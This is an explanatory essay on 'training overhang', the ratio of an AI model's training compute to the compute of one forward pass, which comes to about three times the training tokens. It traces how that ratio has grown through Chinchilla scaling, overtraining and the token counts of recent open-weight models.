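# Training overhang: the ratio of training cost to inference cost, and how it grows with dataset size

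## What training overhang is, and why it is about three times the number of training tokens

Training overhang is the compute needed to train an AI model divided by the compute needed to run the finished model once. To train a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), a developer runs many copies of the model at the same time across thousands of chips, with each copy processing different text. After training, the developer can use the same chips to run the finished model. Since a single run takes very little compute compared with training, the chips can then do an enormous amount of work.

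The imbalance between training and inference costs was already clear in 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Training took several thousand petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations per second for 24 hours. Yet the trained model could write a hundred pages for a few cents' worth of electricity.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, named training overhang in a 2023 forecast of what language models would be like in 2030. He defined it as the "ratio of training to inference cost", where inference means running a trained model to get output from it. He used the ratio to set a lower bound on how many copies of a model its developer could run once training finished, since the developer must have had enough chips to train it. He also argued that the ratio is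 roughly proportional to the size of the training dataset and would keep rising as datasets grew. His central estimate for 2030 was enough computing for 1.8 million years of work at human speed.

The term is rarely used outside that forecast, but other people estimate the same quantity under other names. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) describes the switch from training a model to running copies of it, and cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who estimates "millions" of copies. Ord calls that number "a key parameter for AI governance" because it affects how much a new model can affect the world on the day it is ready. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, also expected the training hardware for a very capable model to run millions of copies of it.

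### The terms in the calculation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Its parameters are the numbers set by training, and GPT-3 has about 175 billion of them. A forward pass is one run of the model over one token. The token is converted to a list of numbers, each layer in turn multiplies its input by parameters and adds up the products, and the model outputs a score for every possible next token. A chatbot makes one forward pass for each token of the prompt and each token of its reply, so a ratio that counts forward passes covers both reading and writing.

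Training consists of forward passes plus corrections. The software compares the model's scores with the token that actually came next, then runs a backward pass, working back through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error and moves on to the next batch of text. In the standard training run in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), each batch held 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about half a million tokens, and the run went through 250,000 batches. Many chips can share one batch because its tokens can be processed at the same time, and this is where the parallel copies come from.

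The usual unit for comparing training with inference is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the number of FLOPs used in training depends on the size of the model, the volume of data, how often the developer reuses the data, and the training method. Calculating the ratio requires only two quantities. N is the number of parameters that take part in processing a token, and D is the number of tokens that the developer puts through the model in training.

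### Why the ratio is 3D

A layer that turns three numbers into two has six parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. To compute the outputs, the chip multiplies each parameter by its input and adds the product to a running total. That makes six multiplications and six additions, or two FLOP per parameter. The ratio is the same for a layer of any size, so a forward pass over one token takes about 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters.

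The backward pass costs about twice as much. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open coding model, gives the reason. For every layer the software must work out two things: how the error would change if each parameter changed, which shows how to adjust the layer, and how the error would change if each number entering the layer changed, which it needs in order to continue into the layer before. Each of these is a multiplication about as large as the one in the forward pass. So the backward pass comes to about 4N FLOP, and the rest is short:

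- Cost of training on one token: 2N + 4N = 6N
- Training compute: C ≈ 6N × D = 6ND
- Cost of one forward pass: about 2N
- Training overhang: R = C ÷ 2N ≈ 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

Training a model on one token takes as much computing as having it read or write three. The computing used to train a model on a trillion tokens would therefore let it read or write three trillion. The overhang is a number of tokens, and it doesn't depend on the model's parameter count, N, which cancels out.

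The size of the model does not affect the ratio, because it increases training compute and inference compute by the same factor. A reader commenting on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* pointed out that a model with ten times the parameters and the same training data takes ten times as much compute to train and ten times as much to run. The reader added that developers in practice train larger models on more data, so the ratio would go up.

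According to a comment on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, a model three times larger takes nine times as much compute to train and three times as much to run. This is consistent with an overhang of about three times the number of training tokens if the larger model is also trained on three times as much text. By the formula 6ND, tripling the parameters triples the training compute, and tripling the text triples it again. The ratio of training to inference compute grows only because of the additional text, since tripling the parameters triples both.

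Kaplan and colleagues used the 6N count in 2020, and it is still the usual one. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses the standard count of two FLOP per parameter per token for the forward pass. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the compute for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, as 6ND.

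### GPT-3 worked through

Brown and colleagues report that OpenAI trained the largest GPT-3 model, which has 174.6 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens using 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. One forward pass takes two FLOP per parameter, or about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Dividing the training compute by this figure gives about 900 billion forward passes, three times the number of training tokens.

To make GPT-3's overhang of 900 billion tokens easier to grasp, Steinhardt converted it into years of human thought. He assumed that people think at 380 words a minute. At four tokens to three words, that is about 507 tokens a minute, which he rounded to 500. A year has 525,600 minutes, so a person thinking nonstop at this pace would get through about 263 million tokens in a year, or one human-year. GPT-3's overhang is roughly 3,400 human-years.

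That year assumes nonstop work, with no sleep. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, which at the same pace makes 60 million tokens, so GPT-3's overhang of 900 billion tokens equals 15,000 working years. This is about 4.4 times the first figure, and it is the better one for comparing the model with full-time staff.

A human-year is an amount of work, so the number of copies needed depends on how quickly the work is done. If the chips ran as efficiently in use as in training, they would finish the 3,400 human-years of work in the time it took to train the model. If training took three months, for example, that would require about 14,000 copies running side by side at human pace. Doing the same work over a year would require only 3,400 copies.

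### How much the 380 words can bear

The figure of about 380 words a minute comes from a 1990 experiment on inner speech, the experience of talking silently to oneself, in which people solved problems in their heads. The words counted were fragments, and the same thoughts expanded into complete sentences came to more than 4,000 words a minute. Steinhardt compared the 380 with better-known speeds for speaking (about 160 words a minute), reading (300) and listening (perhaps 400), and chose it largely because most of the numbers fell between 300 and 400.

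GPT-3's overhang would be about 8,000 human-years at speaking speed, but about 300 at the full-sentence rate of 4,000 words a minute. It is hard to say which rate better matches a token of model output. Models usually write in full sentences, which might favour the higher rate and so the lower total. But nobody produces finished prose that fast, and Steinhardt noted that models also write things, such as computer code, that would take a person much longer than thinking does.

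Psychology offers little help here. *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions* (Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel, 2016) found that people say full sentences faster in their heads than aloud, but the participants timed themselves, and the researchers wanted physical measurements to check the result. The gap between 380 and 4,000 depends on how much thought compresses language. According to *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, some researchers have dropped compression from their model of inner speech because they think nobody can measure it. Other psychologists report that some adults, who presumably still think, have no inner speech at all.

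The conversion from words to tokens is also uncertain. Steinhardt suspected that 1.5 or even 2 tokens per word would be more realistic, which would lower the estimate for GPT-3 to about 3,000 or 2,250 human-years. One commenter on devrandom's post puts human thought at nine tokens a second, or 540 a minute. That is close to Steinhardt's figure, but it is weak support because the commenter gives no source.

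The human-year is best treated as a fixed unit of 263 million tokens. Every model's overhang is divided by the same number, so if one model's overhang is ten times another's, it stays ten times as large whatever the true speed of thought. But it would be a mistake to read "3,400 human-years" as the output of 3,400 people, because the ratio doesn't measure how many tokens a model needs to finish a given piece of work.

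### The ratio across real models

The table repeats this calculation for six models. The figures for parameters, tokens and training compute come from Brown and colleagues for GPT-3, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and from *UberWeb* (2026) for the two recent models. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Overhang (tokens) | Human-years |
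|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, smallest version | 125 million | 300 billion | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 900 billion | 3,400 |
| GPT-3, largest version | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 900 billion | 3,400 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10²³ | 975 billion | 3,700 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10²³ | 4 trillion | 15,300 |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 51 trillion | 194,000 |
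| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | 108 trillion | 411,000 |

The two versions of GPT-3 have the same overhang, even though their training compute differs about 1,400-fold. DeepMind used nearly the same compute to train Gopher and Chinchilla, but Chinchilla is a quarter of the size and was trained on about four times as much text, so its overhang is about four times as large.

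Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most extreme case. It took only slightly more computing to train than GPT-3 and has 120 times the overhang. A larger overhang means more tokens for the same money, not a better model. Whether 411,000 human-years of a very small model are worth more than 15,300 of a larger one depends on what each model can do.

Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of its network consists of separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The model has 400 billion parameters, but each token passes through only 13 billion, called the active parameters. N should be the number of active parameters, because the rest aren't used in the computation for that token. *UberWeb* follows this convention for its training figures. Dividing the correct training compute by the compute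 for a forward pass over all 400 billion parameters would give an overhang about 31 times too small. (Using 400 billion in both calculations would give the right ratio, but only because the errors cancel.) The idle parameters still take up memory, which adds to the cost of running the model.

The factor of three holds even in designs where the 2N and 6N figures do not. Brown and colleagues also tabulated compute for T5, an older family of models in which only half of the parameters handle any given token. They counted one FLOP per parameter for the forward pass and three for training. The ratio is three because the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass in both T5 and GPT-3.

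D counts every token the developer puts through the model, including repeats, so a text that goes through four times counts four times. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts this way for fine-tuning, the later training on smaller, chosen sets of examples. It multiplies the length of the examples by the number of passes. Kaplan and colleagues' standard run covered about 131 billion tokens, but their training text held only about 22 billion, so the run went over the text nearly six times. The overhang of a model from that run is three times 131 billion, or about 393 billion tokens. Counting only unique tokens would give about 67 billion.

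### What the shortcut leaves out

The biggest omission in the arithmetic is attention, the operation that relates each token to the tokens before it. Attention includes multiplications that don't use any parameters, and their number grows with the length of the text. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a forward pass takes 2N plus 2 × (number of layers) × (length of text) × (width of the model) operations per token, where the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the network. For a model of the usual proportions, the extra term divided by 2N is the length of the text divided by twelve times the width.

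GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, and OpenAI trained it on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so attention added about 1.4 percent to the computing. Brown and colleagues left attention out of their estimate because it typically took less than 10 percent of the computing in the models they examined. Kaplan and colleagues also left it out.

Leaving out attention affects the ratio less than it affects the compute figure for either training or inference. According to *CWM*, the backward pass through attention also takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much compute on attention as a forward pass does, just as it does on the parameters, so the attention term cancels along with N. The result 3D holds if people use the model on texts of about the same length as those it trained on. When they use it on much longer texts, the forward pass takes more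 compute per token than it did in training, and the overhang shrinks. For a model with GPT-3's dimensions processing 128,000 tokens at a time, attention would add nearly 90 percent to the compute for a forward pass, and the overhang would fall from 900 billion tokens to a little under 500 billion.

A smaller omission is the compute needed to score every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) includes a term for this in its fuller formula. The term becomes small relative to 2N as models grow, but leaving it out can distort estimates for small models. This term, too, applies to both the forward and backward passes.

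Refining the formula would not correct three larger errors. C counts only the final training run, not the experiments and failed attempts before it. It also assumes that the text already exists, but in reinforcement learning the model must generate its own attempts at a task before it can learn from them, so each token takes more compute than three forward passes. Finally, the division treats a FLOP in inference as equal to a FLOP in training, though chips usually perform fewer FLOPs per second when a model generates text than when it trains. The first two errors make R = 3D too low as a measure of all the compute the developer used. The third makes it too high as a measure of how much inference the developer could run on the same chips in the same time, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

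### Other things called "overhang"

In writing about AI, "overhang" more often has a different sense, from the older phrase "hardware overhang" or "computing overhang". The LessWrong wiki entry *Computing Overhang* defines this as a situation where new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. The worry is that chips will already be plentiful when someone finds the method that makes them dangerous, so very capable systems will appear everywhere within a short time. The entry cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from better hardware and about 43,000 from better algorithms. LessWrong's references include a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon.

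In debates about pausing AI development, the meaning of the phrase has changed again. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes a hypothetical five-year ban on AI progress. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends developers can immediately train much larger systems, and progress is rapid for a while. Here the overhang is the gap between the training runs developers carry out and those they could carry out. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) uses nearly the same definition, and measures the overhang by how quickly leading laboratories could make their systems more capable if the rules allowed it.

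Because of this confusion, Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, advised people to avoid the term or define it every time. A commenter listed half a dozen ways that different people used it. One was the asymmetry between the compute needed to build a system and the compute needed to run it, which is essentially training overhang. devrandom's post mixes two senses of the term. It defines compute overhang as enough hardware for many powerful systems existing by the time the software arrives, but supports the claim by counting how many copies the training cluster could run.

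A hardware overhang depends on the world's stock of chips and on algorithms nobody has found yet, so it changes from year to year and nobody can measure it directly. Training overhang is a property of a single model and follows from its training data, so it doesn't change as the world adds chips. GPT-3's has been 900 billion tokens since 2020.

A more awkward objection comes from a reply on the AI Impacts blog, which accepts that some people have used "overhang" to mean the cheapness of inference, but argues that small changes in the mismatch between training and running costs hardly affect any decision, and that the absolute cost of inference matters more. For most purposes this seems right. A thief who steals a model's parameters, or a customer who rents the model by the token, has to pay for inference and has no reason to care what the training cost. The ratio matters particularly to a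 developer who has just finished training and still has the chips, because it is the right starting point for estimating how much work that developer could do in the following months without buying anything.

Training overhang also differs from the ratio of a company's total training compute to its total inference compute, because it divides training compute by the compute for a single forward pass rather than for all inference. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives an example in which the best split of a 300 zettaFLOP budget (one zettaFLOP is 10²¹ FLOP) is 200 for training and 100 for inference. The ratio in that example is two, while GPT-3's training overhang is 900 billion.

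If a model processes T tokens in use over its lifetime, inference takes 2NT operations in total, and training takes 3D/T times as many. A two-to-one split of compute between training and inference therefore means that the model processed 1.5 times as many tokens in use as in training. When inference has used as much compute as training, T equals 3D, so the number of tokens processed in use equals the training overhang.

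## Why datasets, and with them the ratio, grow as training budgets grow

A model's overhang is about three times its number of training tokens, so it grows only when developers train on more text. They can instead use a bigger budget entirely for a larger model, and for a couple of years they did roughly that. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, has 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3 and nearly twice as many as Gopher, but all three trained on about 300 billion tokens.

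*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) showed that the large language models of the time were much too large for their training compute, and that smaller models trained on more text would have performed better with the same compute. This result, known as Chinchilla scaling, is the main reason to expect the overhang to grow with training budgets.

### The Chinchilla experiments

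The DeepMind researchers wanted to know how to split a fixed compute budget between N and D to get the lowest loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

They estimated the best split in three ways. For one estimate they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. For another they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. If the model is too small, extra text does little for it, and if it is too large, the budget runs out before it has processed enough text. Plotted against size, the loss forms a valley, and the bottom of the valley marks the best size for that budget. Last, they fitted a single formula to the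 results of all the runs:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The next term is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the last is the penalty for training on limited text. Halving the parameter penalty takes about 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes about 12 times as many tokens. Enlarging only the model soon yields little, because the data penalty doesn't change.

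In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) offer an explanation for why loss falls slowly as data grows. Text contains many patterns, most of them rare. The common ones appear early in training, so later text mostly repeats them and adds a few rarer ones. The derivation assumes that a model learns a pattern the first time it appears, which is surely too simple, but the resulting curve has the right shape.

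In all three estimates, the best N and the best D grow roughly as the square root of the compute budget. The exponent for D was 0.50 from the training curves, 0.51 from the fixed budgets and 0.54 from the formula. The team repeated the fixed-budget experiment on two other datasets and got 0.50 for web text and 0.47 for code. Other developers drew a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter from the paper.

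DeepMind tested the result by training a smaller model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6 percent of MMLU's exam-style questions, which cover 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. The test is convincing, but it compares only one pair of large models, and Hoffmann and colleagues had no runs of intermediate size to check.

### The square-root rule

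If tokens per parameter (r) stay fixed, the overhang follows directly from the compute budget:

- N = D ÷ r
- C = 6ND = 6D² ÷ r
- D = √(r × C ÷ 6)
- R = 3D = √(1.5 × r × C)

Chinchilla has an r of 20 tokens per parameter and a training compute C of 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP, which gives an overhang of 4.2 trillion tokens, three times the 1.4 trillion it was trained on. With r fixed, 100 times the compute gives 10 times the overhang. The other factor of 10 goes into a larger model, which doesn't affect the overhang.

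The assumption that r stays fixed is less certain than the wide use of the number 20 suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to project how many training tokens a trillion-parameter model needs. The training curves gave 21 trillion, the fixed budgets 27 trillion, and the fitted formula 94 trillion. Under the formula, the best r rises from 27 at a billion parameters to 94 at a trillion, and 100 times the compute gives 12 times the overhang. The gap is smaller at equal compute. For a budget of about 10²⁶ FLOP, the formula gives roughly twice as many tokens as the training curves.

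The researchers also found that the best model size grew more slowly at their largest budgets than at their smallest, and warned that they might still be overestimating it. If so, the square-root rule slightly underestimates how fast datasets should grow. Applying these results to later models also requires a long extrapolation. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with nearly 13,000 times the compute of the largest of the nine budgets.

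### The earlier law, and later estimates

Kaplan and colleagues had given different advice in 2020: a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Under that rule, dataset size D grows as compute C to the power 0.27, so 100 times the compute multiplies the overhang by about 3.5.

The difference becomes large over a few years of growth. Llama 3.1 405B took about 120 times as much compute to train as GPT-3. If Meta had scaled up from GPT-3 by Kaplan's law, it would have trained a model with nearly 6 trillion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, with an overhang of about 12,500 human-years. The model it actually trained has an overhang of 178,000 human-years.

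Hoffmann and colleagues trace the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and the last part of that decline improves the model noticeably. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, set for about 130 billion tokens, for all their models. Loss measured partway through such a run is worse than the loss of a run planned to stop there. This made shorter runs look worse than they should have, which contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Most of Kaplan's models were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar account: Kaplan's optimum came from the early part of training, which favoured larger models trained for fewer steps.

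DeepMind also compared the two laws at 10²¹ FLOP by training a model with 4.74 billion parameters, close to Kaplan's recommendation, and one with 2.80 billion, close to Chinchilla's. The smaller model had the lower final loss.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partly reconstructed the DeepMind data and disputed the uncertainty ranges around the fitted Chinchilla formula. One range for the exponent of N ran only from 0.454 to 0.455, which is implausibly narrow for a few hundred training runs. Their revised fit has exponents of 0.35 for the parameter penalty and 0.37 for the data penalty. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, list these exponents alongside three newer pairs that Merrill and other colleagues estimated in 2026 for three families of language models.

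The exponent for D equals the parameter exponent divided by the sum of the two, so each pair implies a growth rate for the overhang:

| Estimate | D grows as C to the power | Overhang after 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.27 | 3.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, training curves | 0.50 | 10 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | 0.51 | 10.5 times |
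| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | 0.54 | 12 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.49 | 9.4 times |
| Merrill and colleagues, 2026, three families | 0.44 to 0.54 | 7.6 to 12 times |

Estimates since 2022 fall on both sides of the square root, and none is close to Kaplan's figure. A reasonable estimate for forecasting the overhang is about ten times, give or take a quarter, as long as r is chosen only to get the lowest loss from a training budget.

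### Why developers train past the optimum

In practice r depends on more than that. The Chinchilla optimum counts the cost of training and leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model is cheaper for every token it reads or writes, so a developer who expects heavy use can save compute overall by training a smaller model for longer than Chinchilla scaling advises. This is overtraining. (The name is unfortunate, since the extra training does the model no harm.)

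Suppose a developer starts from the optimum and halves the parameter count N, but wants the same loss. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the data penalty at the optimum is 0.34 ÷ 0.28, or 1.21, times the parameter penalty. Halving N raises the parameter penalty by 27 percent, so the data penalty has to fall by 22 percent to compensate, which takes 2.42 times as many tokens. With half the parameters and 2.42 times the tokens, the new model takes 21 percent more compute to train, and its overhang is 2.42 times as large.

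Whether this pays depends on T, the number of tokens the model will process in use. Training and inference together cost 6ND + 2NT. If the developer shrinks the model to a fraction s of its size and needs m times the data to restore the loss, the smaller model costs less in total once

T > 3D × (sm − 1) ÷ (1 − s)

where D is the original number of training tokens. For half the size, that is 3D × 0.208 ÷ 0.5, or 1.25D. The multiplier m comes from the loss formula, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28:

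m = [1 − (β/α) × (s^−α − 1)]^(−1/β)

| Size relative to the optimum | Training tokens and overhang | Training compute | Pays once tokens served exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 1.37 times | +3% | 0.34 D |
| Half | 2.42 times | +21% | 1.25 D |
| A quarter | 11.5 times | +189% | 7.5 D |

Training a model slightly smaller than the optimal size to the same loss takes little extra compute, so a developer who expects to serve even a third as many tokens as the model trained on should make it a quarter smaller. The extra training compute rises steeply with further reductions. Under the formula, a model smaller than about a tenth of the optimal size could not reach the same loss with any amount of text, because its parameter penalty alone would be too large.

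For a model like Chinchilla, with 1.4 trillion training tokens, the half-size version saves compute overall once it has served about 1.75 trillion tokens. A service handling ten billion tokens a day would reach that point in about six months. The exact exponents make only a modest difference. With Besiroglu and colleagues' values, halving the model takes 2.5 times the data and 26 percent more training compute, and the smaller model saves compute overall after serving about 1.6 times as many tokens as the full-size model was trained on.

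### How far overtraining can go

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned this trade-off into a general method. They fix the model's quality and the number of tokens it will serve, then search numerically for the N and D that reach that quality with the least total training and inference compute, because no simple formula gives the answer. The method needs an estimate of demand before training starts. It also assumes that demand doesn't depend on model size, though a smaller model responds faster and may attract more use.

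Sardana, Portes and Doubov's *How Long Should You Train Your Language Model?* considers a developer who wants a model as good as a 13-billion-parameter one trained at the Chinchilla optimum, and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens at inference. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.1 times as much text raises training compute from about 4.5 × 10²² to 5.2 × 10²² FLOP, but lowers inference compute from 5.2 × 10²² to 2.8 × 10²². Total compute falls by 17 percent, and the overhang grows from 1.7 trillion tokens to about 3.6 trillion.

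The case for small models is much stronger when measured in money than in compute, because chips generating text usually run far below their peak speed. Sardana and colleagues assumed that a chip reaches 50 percent of its peak in training and only 1 percent when writing output. They considered a developer who expects 10 trillion tokens of use and wants a model as good as a compute-optimal one with 70 billion parameters, which under the fitted formula is trained on 4.26 trillion tokens. The developer would use the least compute overall by training a 41.6-billion-parameter model on 7.9 trillion tokens. It would spend the least money with 21.5 billion parameters and 27 trillion tokens, which cuts the total cost to less than half that of the 70-billion-parameter model. The overhang is 13 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model, 24 trillion for the model that minimizes compute and 81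 trillion for the one that minimizes cost.

Low chip speeds in use therefore lead to a higher R, but the developer can use less of it in a given time. A developer who plans to sample many answers to each question has another reason to choose a small model.

A model with 21.5 billion parameters trained on 27 trillion tokens has over 1,200 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues rarely tested ratios above about 100. To find out whether models keep improving at such high ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, at ratios from 10 to 10,000, without repeating any text. Loss and errors on a broad set of test questions kept falling across the whole range. But only the smallest model size was trained at 10,000 tokens per parameter. No other size went past 1,000, and the largest had one run, at 20.

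The experiment was partly a response to Harm de Vries, who had suggested in 2023 that a model below about 30 percent of the optimal size could never catch up, however much text it was trained on. Sardana and colleagues found no plateau, which gives his suggestion no support but doesn't quite settle the question, because a loss curve can keep falling forever while approaching a limit above the target.

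They also found that very long training helped less than the formula had implied. When they fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it put the loss that no model could remove at 0.17. Including all the runs raised that estimate to 1.45, which leaves far less for extra text to remove. None of the fits described the smallest model's longest runs well. Starting from 20 tokens per parameter, halving the model's size raises the figure to about 97, which is inside the range that DeepMind tested. Cutting the model to a quarter of its size raises it past 900, so the bottom row of the overtraining table is probably optimistic. A developer who wanted a quarter-size model would then need more than 11.5 times the text, which would increase the overhang further, but fewer developers would find it worthwhile.

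### What developers have actually done

From Llama 1 to Llama 3, Meta trained each generation of its models on more tokens per parameter. Sardana, Portes and Doubov put the figure at about 20 for the 65-billion-parameter Llama 1 of February 2023, almost 30 for Llama 2 70B and over 200 for Llama 3 70B.

The broadest measurement is an August 2025 analysis by Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. They found that training tokens per active parameter had grown 3.1 times a year since 2022 in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The table covers 37 models from March 2022 to July 2025 and has a ratio for 33 of them. A few entries are guesses, such as the count for xAI's Grok-1, which is marked "speculative confidence".

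The ratio r rises when developers train on more text and also when they use fewer active parameters, but only the amount of text affects the overhang R, so r's growth of 3.1 times a year is not the growth rate of the overhang. Meta trained both Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, so they have nearly the same overhang, even though the first has 214 tokens per parameter and the second has 38.5. Much of the recent rise in r comes from the switch to mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 484 training tokens per active parameter but only 15.5 per parameter overall. Hoffmann and colleagues derived their rule of 20 tokens per parameter for models that use every parameter on every token, so 20 may not be the right benchmark for Kimi K2's active parameters.

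The next table gives the overhang. Most of the figures from Llama 3.1 onward come from *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), a personal web page that collects token counts from developers' reports and was last updated on 13 February 2026. For Chinchilla, the table uses DeepMind's count of 1.4 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 1.34 trillion that a later paper's compute figure implies.

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Overhang in human-years |
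|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3,400 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 16,000 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 | 22,800 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 171,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 178,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 169,000 |
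| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 2,350 | 457,000 |
| Qwen3-235B | May 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 1,640 | 411,000 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 177,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 953 | 348,000 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 713 | 325,000 |

The count for Kimi K2.5 is the tracker's own sum. Moonshot made the model by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images.

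The square-root rule lets us separate the growth in overhang caused by compute from the growth caused by r. Between Chinchilla and Llama 3.1 405B, the overhang rose 11-fold. Compute rose about 65-fold, which accounts for a factor of 8, and r nearly doubled, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. Between Chinchilla and Qwen3-235B, the overhang rose 26-fold. Compute rose only about 8-fold, which accounts for a factor of 2.8, and r rose 82-fold, which accounts for the other factor of 9. Qwen3-235B therefore has more than twice the overhang of Llama 3.1 405B, although it was trained with about an eighth of the compute.

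So D has risen as well as r, but not steadily. The largest disclosed token count rose from 0.3 trillion in 2020 to 15.6 trillion in July 2024 and 40 trillion in April 2025, and no model added to the tracker over the following ten months exceeded it. Individual developers were still increasing their own counts. Alibaba trained Qwen-72B on 3 trillion tokens in late 2023 and Qwen3 on 36 trillion about a year and a half later. Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5, went from 23 trillion to 28.5 trillion between its 2025 and 2026 models. Other developers seem to be catching up with a record that has stalled, perhaps because human text is limited, though ten months is too short to be sure.

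The biggest gap in the evidence is closed models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose D for their leading systems. Some developers of open-weight models, such as Mistral, don't either. Closed developers with many customers have a strong incentive to overtrain, and they may have text that others lack. They also have much more compute than Zhipu or Moonshot, which under the square-root rule would give them a larger overhang at any given r. It would be surprising if their overhangs were much smaller than those of open-weight models, but this is an inference from incentives, and no published counts exist to check it.

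### How much training would pay

Developers can use scaling laws to decide how to divide a training budget, but not how big it should be. Hao and Merrill address the second question with an economic model of a firm that has a monopoly on selling a language model's output. In the compute-bound case, where the firm can get as much text as it wants, it chooses the model size N, the dataset size D and the number of tokens to sell, T. A better model fetches a higher price per token, but a larger one costs more to train and run, because the firm pays the market price of compute for all 6ND + 2NT operations.

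How fast the most profitable dataset size, D, grows depends on how much more customers will pay as quality improves. If the price they will pay rises with the logarithm of quality, D grows at most in proportion to the FLOP a dollar buys, so doubling FLOP per dollar would at most double the overhang. If the price rises linearly with quality, the most generous case considered, D can grow as fast as FLOP per dollar to the power 1.43, and the same doubling would multiply the overhang by up to 2.7.

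Better training methods add to this. Hao and Merrill use Epoch AI's estimates that FLOP per dollar grows 1.37 times a year and that improved methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 a year. At those rates, D, and so the overhang, can grow by up to about 2.4 times a year in the logarithmic case. Training tokens grew at a similar rate between Chinchilla and Kimi K2.5, about 2.2 times a year, though a different choice of models would give a different rate.

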